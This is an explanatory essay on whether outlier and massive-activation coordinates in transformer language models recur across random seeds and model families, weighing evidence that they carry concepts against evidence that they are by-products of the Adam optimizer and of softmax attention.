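# Whether concept-carrying hidden coordinates recur across random seeds and model families

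## What a hidden coordinate is, and three ways it could recur

A transformer language model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Each layer adds to that vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Most of the numbers stay small, but in many models a few grow large, and changing those few can wreck the model or switch the language it writes in.

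Meta's LLaMA2-7B (2023), whose hidden vector has 4,096 entries, is a clear case. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that entries 1415 and 2533 take very large values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The four largest values at one layer were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The largest was about 13,000 times that layer's median magnitude of 0.2.

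Suppose Meta trained the model again, with the same design and the same text, and changed only the random seed: the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the initial weights and often the order of the data. Would entries 1415 and 2533 be huge again? Perhaps two other entries would take their place, or the new model would do the same job without relying on any single entry. The same questions arise for a model from another developer. If an entry comes back in every run, it may be something that language models need, and then the work of understanding it carries over to the next model. (It may also be a mark that the training method leaves on every model regardless of what the model has learned, and that would come back just as reliably.)

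### Coordinates, directions and neurons

The per-token vector is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because a layer's results reach later layers only through it. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a stored vector for that token. An attention block reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, moves information between tokens, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream. A feed-forward block, or MLP, reads and writes in the same way but works on each token separately. After the last block, a matrix called the output head turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

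A hidden coordinate is one numbered entry of the residual stream vector, such as entry 2533 of 4,096. Papers also call it a channel, a dimension or a feature dimension. A direction is a set of weights, one for each coordinate, and the vector's projection onto that direction is the weighted sum of its entries. Coordinate 2533 is the direction with weight 1 on entry 2533 and 0 on the rest, whereas almost all directions have more than one nonzero weight.

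An MLP neuron is neither. It sits inside a feed-forward block, between the reading and the writing. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the block as

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The part in brackets gives one number per neuron. The block applies the nonlinearity σ to each number separately, and W_out then mixes the results and sends them back to the stream. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 of these neurons across its 24 layers, but 1,024 hidden coordinates, which all the layers share.

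σ acts on each neuron separately, so neurons have natural axes. For example, the nonlinearity ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the inputs 3 and −4 into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by a quarter-turn, it becomes 4 and 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 3 and −4. The results differ, so rotating the axes changes what the block computes. Reordering the neurons doesn't change it, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses this fact in proving that a disguised transformer computes the same outputs as the original. Elhage and colleagues call axes like the neurons' a privileged basis, meaning that some feature of the model makes them different from randomly chosen axes. In 2021, they listed MLP activations as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as not having one.

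### The rotation argument

The residual stream is not on that list because of a symmetry, which *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) states as a theorem. Let x be one token's vector, written as a row, and let Q be an orthogonal matrix. Multiplying by Q rotates (and perhaps reflects) the space without changing the length of any vector, and multiplying by its transpose Qᵀ undoes this. The theorem concerns an edit to the model that uses Q.

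If we multiply the embeddings by the rotation Q, the stream starts at xQ instead of x. We then put Qᵀ in front of every matrix that reads from the stream, so a block with reading matrix R computes xQQᵀR, which equals xR. We also put Q after every matrix that writes to the stream, so each block adds its result in rotated form and the stream remains a rotated copy of the original. Between blocks, the model divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation does not change, so the stream is still a rotated copy after this step. Finally, we put Qᵀ in front of the output head, and the scores are identical to the original model's.

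The edit works only if it applies the same Q to the embeddings, every layer and the output head, as *ARO* (2026) points out. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) use a different rotation at each layer, so they have to insert an extra matrix into the residual stream to convert from one rotation to the next.

After the rotation, the old content of entry 2533 is spread over all 4,096 entries. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) note in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that under a random choice of axes, a large feature contributes about 1/√d of its magnitude to each of d coordinates. Here √d is 64, so a value of 2,622 becomes roughly 41 per entry. The rotated LLaMA2-7B would predict the same words as the original, but no entry would be far larger than the others.

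The symmetry holds in practice. When the 2023 team rotated a trained model of 200 million parameters by a random matrix, its loss (the average prediction error) barely changed from about 3.02. The change was much smaller than the difference between two random seeds. Compression methods also depend on the symmetry. SliceGPT rotates a model to delete its least useful directions, and *QuaRot* (2024) rotates one so that its numbers fit into four bits.

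There is one exception, and it lies in the normalization step. LLaMA2 uses a version called RMSNorm, which replaces entry x_i by

g_i · x_i / RMS(x), where RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared entry.

The division commutes with rotation, but the gain g_i does not, because it is a separate learned multiplier for each coordinate. The older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also has such gains, and it subtracts the average of all the entries. That subtraction removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), so it singles out one direction but no particular coordinate. Ashkboos and colleagues fold the gains into the matrices that read the stream and the subtraction into the matrices that write to it, after which the theorem holds exactly.

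In a finished model, then, the exception only affects how the weights are written down. It could matter more during training, when the optimizer adjusts a separate gain for each coordinate. But when Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single shared gain and without subtracting the mean, coordinates with extreme values still appeared. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the usual optimizer, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

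The architecture gives no coordinate a special meaning, but trained models have special coordinates anyway. The 2023 paper measures this with kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the axes were arbitrary, a vector's entries should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

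A weaker symmetry remains even with the gains and Adam. Swapping entries 7 and 2533 in every matrix, along with their gains, only exchanges two labels in the model. Adam treats each weight separately but applies the same rule to all of them. An explanation of why *some* coordinate becomes special therefore doesn't explain why it should be number 2533. If two runs each picked two special coordinates out of 4,096 at random, the chance that they would share at least one would be about one in a thousand. Agreement well above that rate would suggest that the runs share something that distinguishes one number from another, such as their starting weights.

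### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

"Special" refers to two phenomena that are easily confused. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are unusually large or variable for most tokens. A massive activation is a single huge value at one coordinate and one token. It is nearly constant from text to text, and such values occur at very few tokens.

Sun and colleagues count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state (all the tokens' vectors at one layer). For outliers, they use a test that Tim Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2022, which requires a dimension's magnitude to exceed 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 text sequences. The 6% threshold is much more lenient than requiring "most tokens". They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the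 larger LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

That separation depends on the definitions. Elhage and colleagues count any coordinate that ever passes 6 as an outlier, so a coordinate with one massive activation also qualifies. They found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer. The threshold of 100 can miss the same pattern in small models, where it appears at lower values. For this reason McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, drop the threshold and take the largest coordinate at the attention sink, a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. Two papers that report "outliers" may therefore be counting different things, and comparing their coordinate numbers can mislead.

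### Reading a coordinate and removing it

Reading a coordinate means recording its value at some layer over many texts and looking for what it varies with. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) averages the vectors of 50 sentences in, say, French and picks out the coordinates whose averages change most between a middle layer and the last one, or differ most from those of parallel English sentences. It then overwrites 400 of these coordinates at a single layer, which often makes LLaMA2-7B answer an English prompt in French. A coordinate that passed such tests on its own would be a concept anchor, meaning that reading it reads the concept and removing it removes the concept. This result doesn't show a single anchor, because it changes 400 coordinates, about a tenth of the vector.

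Ablating a coordinate means replacing its value with a fixed one and measuring how much worse the model performs. The result can depend heavily on the replacement value. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no damage. When they instead set the massive activations to their average over many texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

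The model needs these values to be present, but they don't have to vary with the text, so they carry little information about it. The collapse after zeroing is therefore no evidence that the coordinate carries a concept.

The extent of the ablation also matters. Sun and colleagues changed the values once and let the later layers run as normal. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) holds three whole coordinates at zero or at their median after every block, with three randomly chosen coordinates for comparison. This is a harsher test because no later layer can restore the values. Any ablation of a coordinate also depends on the axes, because zeroing entry 2533 in a rotated copy of the model would delete a different direction and have a different effect.

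### Three kinds of recurrence

Imagine two small models, A and B, of the same design and from different seeds, with eight hidden coordinates each.

Coordinate 5 takes extreme values in both models. This is index recurrence, meaning that the same coordinate number stands out in both. The two coordinates may still do different things. For example, coordinate 5 might spike at the first token in A and at full stops in B.

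In counterpart recurrence, a unit in one model responds to the same inputs as a unit in the other, though the two may be numbered differently. For example, suppose coordinate 3 in model A rises whenever the text is French. In model B, coordinate 6 rises on the same French passages, while coordinate 3 does not. Counterparts can be found by running both models on the same text and correlating each unit of A with every unit of B. Gurnee and colleagues do this for MLP neurons, whose numbers would not be expected to match across models.

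In model A, coordinate 8 rises on computer code. No single coordinate of model B does, but B handles code equally well, and the equally weighted sum of its coordinates 1, 2, 4 and 7 rises on code just as A's coordinate 8 does. This is role recurrence, which means that both models perform the same function, even if different units or directions perform it in each. Role recurrence is the easiest kind to find, but finding it may reveal little because any two competent models share many abilities. It is more informative when the role is narrow, such as supplying an attention sink, and someone has shown which units or directions perform it in each model.

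There are three competing views of the evidence. The first is that special coordinates recur because they carry real concepts that any good model of language has to represent, so recurrence is a guide to what is worth studying. The second is that they are by-products of the optimizer or the architecture and would appear whatever concepts the model had learned. Elhage and colleagues suspect the optimizer, while *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to the architecture. The third is that a function recurs but the coordinate that holds it varies by chance, which is why McClendon and colleagues call the massive activation "a stochastic role, not a fixed dimension".

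## The case that recurring coordinates mark real concepts

The argument that special coordinates mark real concepts is that separate training runs find them independently. An accident in one run is unlikely to happen again in a run from another seed. If both runs end up with a unit whose activation rises on French text, the cause is probably something the runs share, most obviously the training text. Some of that text is in French, and a model that can't tell French from English will predict the next word badly. On this view, any model that learns well from this data has to learn the concept, and researchers can use recurrence to decide which units are worth studying.

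Recurrence is stronger evidence that a coordinate carries a real concept when the models are less alike. Two seeds of the same model share an architecture and an optimizer, either of which could produce the same meaningless coordinate in both. The strength of the evidence depends on how often such coordinates reappear. Suppose, for illustration, that a coordinate carrying a concept has an 80% chance of reappearing in a second model, and a meaningless one has a 20% chance. A reappearance then multiplies the odds that the coordinate carries a concept by 0.8/0.2, or four. If meaningless coordinates also reappear 80% of the time, the odds don't change.

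### The universality hypothesis

The best-known version of this idea is the universality claim in *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) about the image classifier InceptionV1. They proposed, as one of three claims they called speculative, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

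Their main example is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. They found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image networks with different designs. The same four networks contain high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. The second example supports the argument better because the researchers had not expected such a feature and were at first confused by it. They later concluded that it helps the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They also saw a couple of low-level features like these form in networks trained on Places365 instead of the usual ImageNet, so ImageNet can't be the whole explanation.

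Olah and colleagues write that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for each one in a new model. If universality is mostly false, they write, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that those models stop changing every year.

The essay calls its evidence anecdotal. It also notes that matching units by correlation can pair units that detect different things. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures. A proper test would first establish what a feature responds to, show that the same feature forms in many models, and then check that the weights around it have the same structure.

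Later work partly does this. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* trains one set of features jointly on a pair of large vision models. A few hundred features shared by both models reach 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy. Joint training could still merge two features that are merely correlated, as in the fur problem. In language models, *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares vectors for 1,036 concepts across three models. Families of related concepts have similar average cosines in all three, while random groups of the same size average about 0.07. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

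These results favour universality, but they concern directions rather than individual coordinates. Rotating a model's hidden space preserves every angle between vectors, so two models could agree on all 536,130 pairwise cosines and still store every concept in different coordinates. *From Stories to Features* compares angles because the models' hidden spaces differ in width and axes. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from image models. It finds nearly identical concept geometry in several model families and cites evidence that a near-rotation can often align two independently trained models.

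So the view applies to hidden coordinates only if the data force the model to learn a concept and training also gives that concept one or a few coordinates of its own. Three studies bear on the second condition.

### A single coordinate that can do a whole task

The strongest result for a single coordinate comes from small, older models. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned (further trained) eight pretrained models on five yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The models had to judge whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether two questions are duplicates (QQP). They ran each task with four random seeds.

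They count a coordinate as an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average, which is a different test from the magnitude thresholds of Sun and colleagues. From 500 training sentences they found the coordinate with the highest variance, which they call the principal outlier dimension, ρ. Then they threw away the rest of the vector and classified each sentence by a single threshold:

label = 1 if x_ρ > μ_ρ + ε, otherwise 0

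Here x_ρ is the sentence's value at that coordinate and μ_ρ is the average value. They tried every shift ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, kept the one that worked best on the training data, and reversed the rule if it was wrong more often than right.

In GPT-2, this rule classified film reviews with 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the full model. The average accuracies over all five tasks, in percent, were:

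| Model | Full model | Principal outlier only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the principal outlier holds task knowledge in the first four models but mostly not in the other four. Even among the first four, the result depends on the task. Pythia-410M scored 91.41% on QNLI either way, but its RTE score fell from 71.88% to 47.66%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

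When every coordinate was tested individually, those with higher variance tended to classify better, but the one with the highest variance was not always the best. On QNLI, using BERT's principal outlier alone lost about 22% of the full model's accuracy, while using the fifth-largest outlier alone lost only 0.56%.

This result is impressive for one coordinate out of several hundred, but it is weaker support for concept anchors than it seems, because fine-tuning put the answer in that coordinate. GPT-2's three largest outliers before fine-tuning were still its three largest afterwards, and Rudman and colleagues conclude that some models adapt the same small set of coordinates to whatever task they learn. A coordinate that can serve for film reviews after one round of training and for duplicate questions after another doesn't stand for either concept. It is more like a reusable slot that was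 already prominent before the model learned the task.

The experiment also tests only half of the definition of an anchor, because it reads the coordinate without removing it. An earlier ablation study, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), set one coordinate at a time to zero and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. The few coordinates that dominate the cosine similarity between vectors did not dominate the model's behaviour. The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning can write an answer into a coordinate that mattered less for ordinary word prediction, and a classifier can read an answer from one coordinate even if the model keeps copies in others.

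### Choosing the output language

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* avoids the fine-tuning problem because it works on models as their developers released them. In LLaMA2-13B, applying the output head to the hidden state at layer 22 of 40 already yields the right content, but in English. The output switches to the target language, such as Japanese, in later layers. Between layer 22 and the last layer, most coordinates change little and a few change a lot, so the study treats those few as candidates for controlling the language.

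The first version of the method ranks each coordinate i by how far its average μ over the 50 or so target-language sentences moves between a middle layer ℓ and the last layer L:

δ_i = |μ_L,i − μ_ℓ,i|

The second version instead compares with parallel English sentences at the last layer. Both versions then overwrite the top 400 entries at one layer with α · μ_L,i, where α sets the strength of the edit.

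The main test prompts the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one. A language classifier checks whether the edited model's output is in the intended language (French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese). The first version succeeded in 91.1% of cases for LLaMA2-7B, 96.9% for LLaMA2-13B and 93.9% for Llama3.1-8B. For Aya23-8B, which has more multilingual training data, it succeeded in only 55.6% of cases overall and 22.8% when the intended language was Chinese. The better of two rival methods, which edit MLP neurons, succeeded in 72.3% of cases on LLaMA2-7B, although its successful translations were somewhat closer to the reference translations.

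The number of coordinates matters for the anchor view. On LLaMA2-7B, a score combining language accuracy and translation quality was 13.62 with 50 coordinates, 14.91 with 100 and 15.80 with 400. The method doesn't need all 400, but this comparison didn't include sets smaller than 50.

It is also unclear how specific these coordinates are to one language. In LLaMA2-7B, the Chinese and Japanese sets share 193 of their 400 coordinates, and the French and Spanish sets share 152, which makes linguistic sense. But the sets for French and Japanese, which are unrelated, still share 88, while two random sets of 400 out of 4,096 would share about 39. Part of each set may therefore carry something more general, such as "not English". Or that part may carry nothing about language, since any coordinate that grows sharply towards the last layer on all text would also have a large δ.

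The second version of the method excludes coordinates that grow equally on English and French text. The two versions agree on 77.6% of their top 50 coordinates but only 44.6% of their top 400. The highest-ranked coordinates therefore probably relate to language, but this is more doubtful for the rest. Overwriting 400 random coordinates would have helped settle the question, but the study compares its method only with the two neuron-editing methods.

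### Reading concepts from signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make the boldest claim for raw coordinates in *The Signs Were Always There*. They kept only the sign of each entry, not its size, and tested 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions, professions and code, in four models (Gemma 3-4B, Qwen 3.5-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B).

First they run every token in the vocabulary through the model on its own, after a start-of-text marker, and record the signs of its vector. Each concept has up to 50 hand-picked anchor tokens, such as the names of animals. For each coordinate, let p_in be the share of anchor tokens with a positive sign and p_out the share among all other tokens. The coordinate's score works out as

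score = (1 + |p_in − p_out|) / 2

If a coordinate is positive for 90% of animal words and 20% of other words, it scores 0.85. A coordinate whose sign is unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5.

But with 2,560 coordinates or more to choose from, the best one will score above 0.5 by luck. To see how far above, Nalagatla and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens and took the best coordinate's score for each. In 95% of these sets it stayed below about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. For the real concepts, the best coordinate averaged 0.854 to 0.877, and every concept beat the random sets in every model. (Mistral's smaller vocabulary has single tokens for only 171 of the 175.)

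Comparison with random sets rules out luck, but it is a weak test. Fifty animal names may also share a typical frequency, length or spelling, and a coordinate that tracks one of these would pass the test too, because fifty arbitrary tokens have nothing in common. A harder test compares each concept with neighbouring ones, such as animals with food. Detection remained good, with an average AUC of 0.977. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random member of the concept above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

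That AUC is for a group of coordinates. For each concept, the method collects every coordinate that scores at least 0.75 and rates a token by the share of them that have the expected sign. In a test on held-out anchor words, the typical group in Gemma had 41 coordinates and an AUC of 0.990. A single coordinate is much worse at identifying a concept's words. Gemma's best single coordinates score 0.877 on average, which could mean, for example, that a coordinate is positive for 90% of its concept's words and 15% of all other tokens. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so the coordinate would also be positive for about 39,000 tokens outside the concept.

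Removing a concept takes even more coordinates. Nalagatla and colleagues flipped the signs of a concept's coordinates while the model was running and measured how much the model's scores for that concept's words changed. In Gemma, the scores of animal words fell by 20.32, compared with 3.59 when they flipped the same number of random coordinates. Flipping another concept's coordinates, excluding those it shares with animals, had about as little effect as flipping random ones. The effect is therefore specific to the concept, but it appeared only after they flipped roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. Flipping also failed to suppress one of the five concepts in Mistral and one in Qwen3-32B, where country words became slightly more likely.

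Making the model talk about a concept requires another set of coordinates. Pushing the coordinates that detect the concept further towards their expected signs has no effect, because most already have those signs. Nalagatla and colleagues instead take a target pattern from the output head's weights and apply it through the attention blocks. This brought up the concept in fluent text in 60–77% of 48 trials per model. The coordinates that this pattern favours are almost unrelated to those that detect the concept, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. If each concept had a single coordinate, that coordinate should work both for detecting the concept and for making the model talk about it.

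### What recurred, and across what

All three studies report consistency, but they mean different things by it, and none compares coordinates between independent pretraining runs.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* describes its coordinates as lying at consistent indices, but this means consistent across the layers of a single model. In LLaMA2-7B, overwriting the same 400 coordinates works at most middle layers, with a success rate above 60% for a suitable α. Some of this consistency is expected, because a large value in the residual stream stays at its coordinate until a later layer cancels it. The study also averages its results over three random seeds, but these only change which 50 sentences it samples. It doesn't check whether the language coordinates have the same indices in LLaMA2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Aya23-8B, though this would be easy because all three have 4,096 hidden coordinates.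 The method succeeds in all four models studied, but it selects coordinates separately for each.

Rudman and colleagues find that the same coordinates recur as outliers across tasks and seeds. In both GPT-2 and RoBERTa, some coordinates were outliers in all 20 fine-tuned copies (five tasks with four seeds each), while in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M no coordinate was an outlier in more than 70% of the copies. But all the copies of a model start from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds vary only the fine-tuning. The copies therefore inherit their outliers, so the recurrence is not evidence that independently trained models develop the same coordinates.

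BERT and DistilBERT come closest to matching in that study, with the same four most common outliers. DistilBERT was made by training a smaller model to imitate BERT, so the similarity is inherited too.

Nalagatla and colleagues cover the widest range of models. Their sign method works on all four language models, and a version that flags harmful prompts also works on four more, including Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-4-3B, which are not transformers. That test used only ten prompts per group. The method also picks coordinates separately in each model, and nobody matched them across models by number or by response. As a control for training, the researchers tested copies of three of the models with random weights. The best coordinates in these copies scored only 0.60 to 0.68, and at most 11 of the 175 concepts passed the 0.75 threshold. Training therefore creates the pattern, but we can't tell from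 this control whether the data or the optimizer is responsible.

Nalagatla and colleagues also found readable signs in two vision models and an audio model, so they lean towards the view that the pattern comes from training transformers by gradient descent rather than from anything specific to language. The universality hypothesis could still hold, since the data could determine which concepts a model learns while the training method makes them readable from single coordinates. But in that case, lining up with a few coordinates would not be evidence that a concept is real, because a spurious grouping of words could line up with coordinates just as well.

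### Sycophancy, honesty and uncertainty

A concept anchor would be most useful for behaviour that matters to a model's users, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), honesty or uncertainty. No study seems to have traced any of these to a single raw coordinate and replicated the result in a second model. Researchers study these behaviours using directions instead.

Some of those directions are very effective. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) trained linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of all the coordinates, and a probe on the residual stream of Google's Gemma-3 detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) ran seven experiments on a small model and found no sign that truth needs more than one dimension. But that dimension is a direction, which can draw on every coordinate in the vector.

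The word "coordinate" can mislead, because a single coordinate may not capture a whole concept. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), it means the projection of the hidden state onto a chosen direction. For refusal, this one number is nearly enough. After the researchers disabled the circuit that produces the refusal signal, restoring the number at layer 15 brought back almost all of what was lost. For sycophancy, replacing the number removed only 29.73% of the shift in the model's preferences that a sycophantic instruction had caused. Replacing everything except that direction removed 48.51%, so more of the effect lies outside the direction than along it.

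Sycophancy may be several behaviours under one name. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and gives each its own small set of directions. Deleting one set made that behaviour undetectable but left the other two as detectable as before. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a single direction can still turn sycophancy up or down because the different kinds share one dominant axis and differ along other dimensions. If even a freely chosen direction can't separate the kinds, a single coordinate is unlikely to, because it is a direction that nobody chose for the purpose.

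## The case that special coordinates are by-products of training

The random-weight controls of Nalagatla and colleagues show that training makes single coordinates readable, but they don't show whether the text or the training method is responsible. The second view is that the method is responsible. Most large language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, and most use softmax attention. If Adam and softmax attention produce extreme coordinates in any model, such coordinates will appear in every seed and every model family, whatever the models have learned.

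In its strongest form, this view implies that recurrence is no evidence that a coordinate carries a concept, because a coordinate created by the optimizer or the attention formula should reappear almost every time. If by-products reappeared 100% of the time and concept-carrying coordinates 80% of the time, a reappearance would be slight evidence that the coordinate does not carry a concept.

### Why Adam treats the axes differently

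Plain gradient descent changes the weights w by subtracting a multiple of the gradient g, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight:

w ← w − ηg

Gradient descent updates the weights w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If we describe the same weights in axes rotated by Q, w becomes Qw and the gradient becomes Qg. The update then gives Qw − ηQg = Q(w − ηg), which is the original result rotated, so the choice of axes doesn't affect the update.

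Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam performs all these operations separately for each weight. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring is the step that breaks the symmetry, because squaring the entries and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating them and then squaring.

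On the first step, m̂ is g and v̂ is g², so Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size, leaving only the sign. In two dimensions, and in units of the learning rate, the gradient (1, 0) produces a step of (1, 0), which has length 1. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), and the step becomes (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Gradient descent would move the same distance in both cases. In 4,096 dimensions, a gradient with one nonzero entry gives Adam a step of length 1, while a gradient spread over all the entries gives a step of length 64.

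This proves that Adam's steps depend on the axes, but it doesn't explain why large values collect on single coordinates. If anything, the first step is longer in directions that don't line up with the axes. The advantage of the axes appears over many steps, when gradients are noisy.

Suppose one direction has a steady gradient of 1 and another, at right angles to it, has a gradient that flips randomly between +10 and −10. If each direction has its own coordinate, the noise doesn't affect the steady one. Adam divides the steady gradient by its typical size, 1, and takes steps of length 1. If the two directions instead lie at 45 degrees to the coordinate axes, each coordinate has an average gradient of 0.71, but the noise raises the gradient's typical size to about 7.1. Each coordinate then moves about 0.1 per step on average, and the total movement along the steady direction is about 0.14,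 a seventh as much as before. Under gradient descent, the average progress would be the same in both cases.

So Adam can learn a pattern faster if the pattern has its own coordinate. This applies to the residual stream because each hidden coordinate has its own row or column of weights in every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The example is only a sketch of how Adam could favour hidden coordinates, since a transformer's gradients are far more complicated.

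Singh tested the dependence on axes in small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. Each test used two copies of a model. In one copy, Singh applied the same rotation to the queries and keys, the vectors whose products give an attention head its scores. A shared rotation does not change these products, so the two copies computed exactly the same function at the start. Both were then trained on the same data in the same order.

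With gradient descent, the copies still matched up to rounding error. With Adam, they differed from the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies whose starting weights differed slightly. By the end of training, their combined query-key matrices differed by 56%. A version of Adam that divides every entry by one shared scale kept the copies together, which suggests that Adam's use of a separate scale for each entry caused the difference. However, Singh rotated axes inside attention heads and did not look for outliers in the residual stream.

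The choice of axes can change which optimizer works better. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) shows that Adam can learn a better classification boundary than gradient descent on the original data, but a worse one after even a small rotation of that data. *PolarAdamW* (2026) explains that nobody notices this dependence in ordinary models because the design of the model fixes the axes. Developers all store weights as the entries of matrices, so Adam has the same kind of axes in every model family.

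### Ruling out the alternatives to Adam

Elhage and colleagues tested other explanations before settling on the Adam optimizer. They used the 200-million-parameter model in which they had counted 20 to 60 outlier dimensions in a typical layer.

To compare models without relying on a threshold, they used kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / [average of (x − μ)²]²

Here x runs over the entries of one token's vector and μ is their average. The expected kurtosis for arbitrary axes is 3, the kurtosis of every bell curve. We can draw a random direction by drawing each entry from a bell curve and rescaling the vector. If every feature lies along a random direction, each coordinate is a weighted sum of bell-curve draws, so it also follows a bell curve. By contrast, a vector with one large entry and 1,279 zeros has a kurtosis of almost 1,280.

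A model could have preferred axes and still show a kurtosis of 3, because features whose strengths follow a bell curve would give that value on any axes.

The normalization step, the first possible cause considered, did not produce the high kurtosis. The model with a single shared gain predicted text as well as the original, and its kurtosis was as high or higher.

The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which made this unlikely, but rounding could still matter during training. To test that, the team trained two more models with rotations built in.

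In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applies the same random rotation when it reads from the stream and reverses it when it writes, so the layers all compute in one set of axes while the stream stores the vectors in another. With perfect arithmetic, this would be the original model with its stream rotated, so only rounding could make it learn differently. The stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, but in the axes that the layers used, the extreme values were about as pronounced as in the original model, as we'd expect if rounding didn't matter.

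In the "independent rotations" model, each read and write has its own rotation, so no two layers share a set of axes. The stream again had a kurtosis of about 3. The extreme values nearly disappeared from the layers' own axes too, apart from a small effect that was strongest in early layers. Elhage and colleagues conclude that outliers emerge when all the layers use the same axes and reinforce one another.

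Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. This is the study's best evidence for the by-product view, because it shows that a model of this size can learn about as well with almost no special coordinates. But kurtosis only detects strong directions that line up with the measured axes. The independently rotated model could still have had a few very strong directions, each spread over many coordinates, so the experiment leaves open whether the model needed special directions.

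The equal loss is consistent with *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), which found that Adam trains transformers worse when the weights are described in randomly rotated axes. The damage grew with the scope of the rotation and was greatest when it mixed weights from the whole model. But rotating only the weights that feed into each neuron left performance intact, and Elhage and colleagues applied rotations of this narrow kind before each read.

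After these tests, Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues write that they "cannot claim to have conclusively put the blame on Adam", since an unidentified mechanism could also be involved. They had ruled out other candidates but had not trained a model without Adam, a more direct test that later researchers carried out.

### Why an attention head needs somewhere to look

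The optimizer is only half of the by-product view. The other half concerns massive activations and starts from the attention formula. An attention head gives each token j a score s_j and turns the scores into weights:

weight_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

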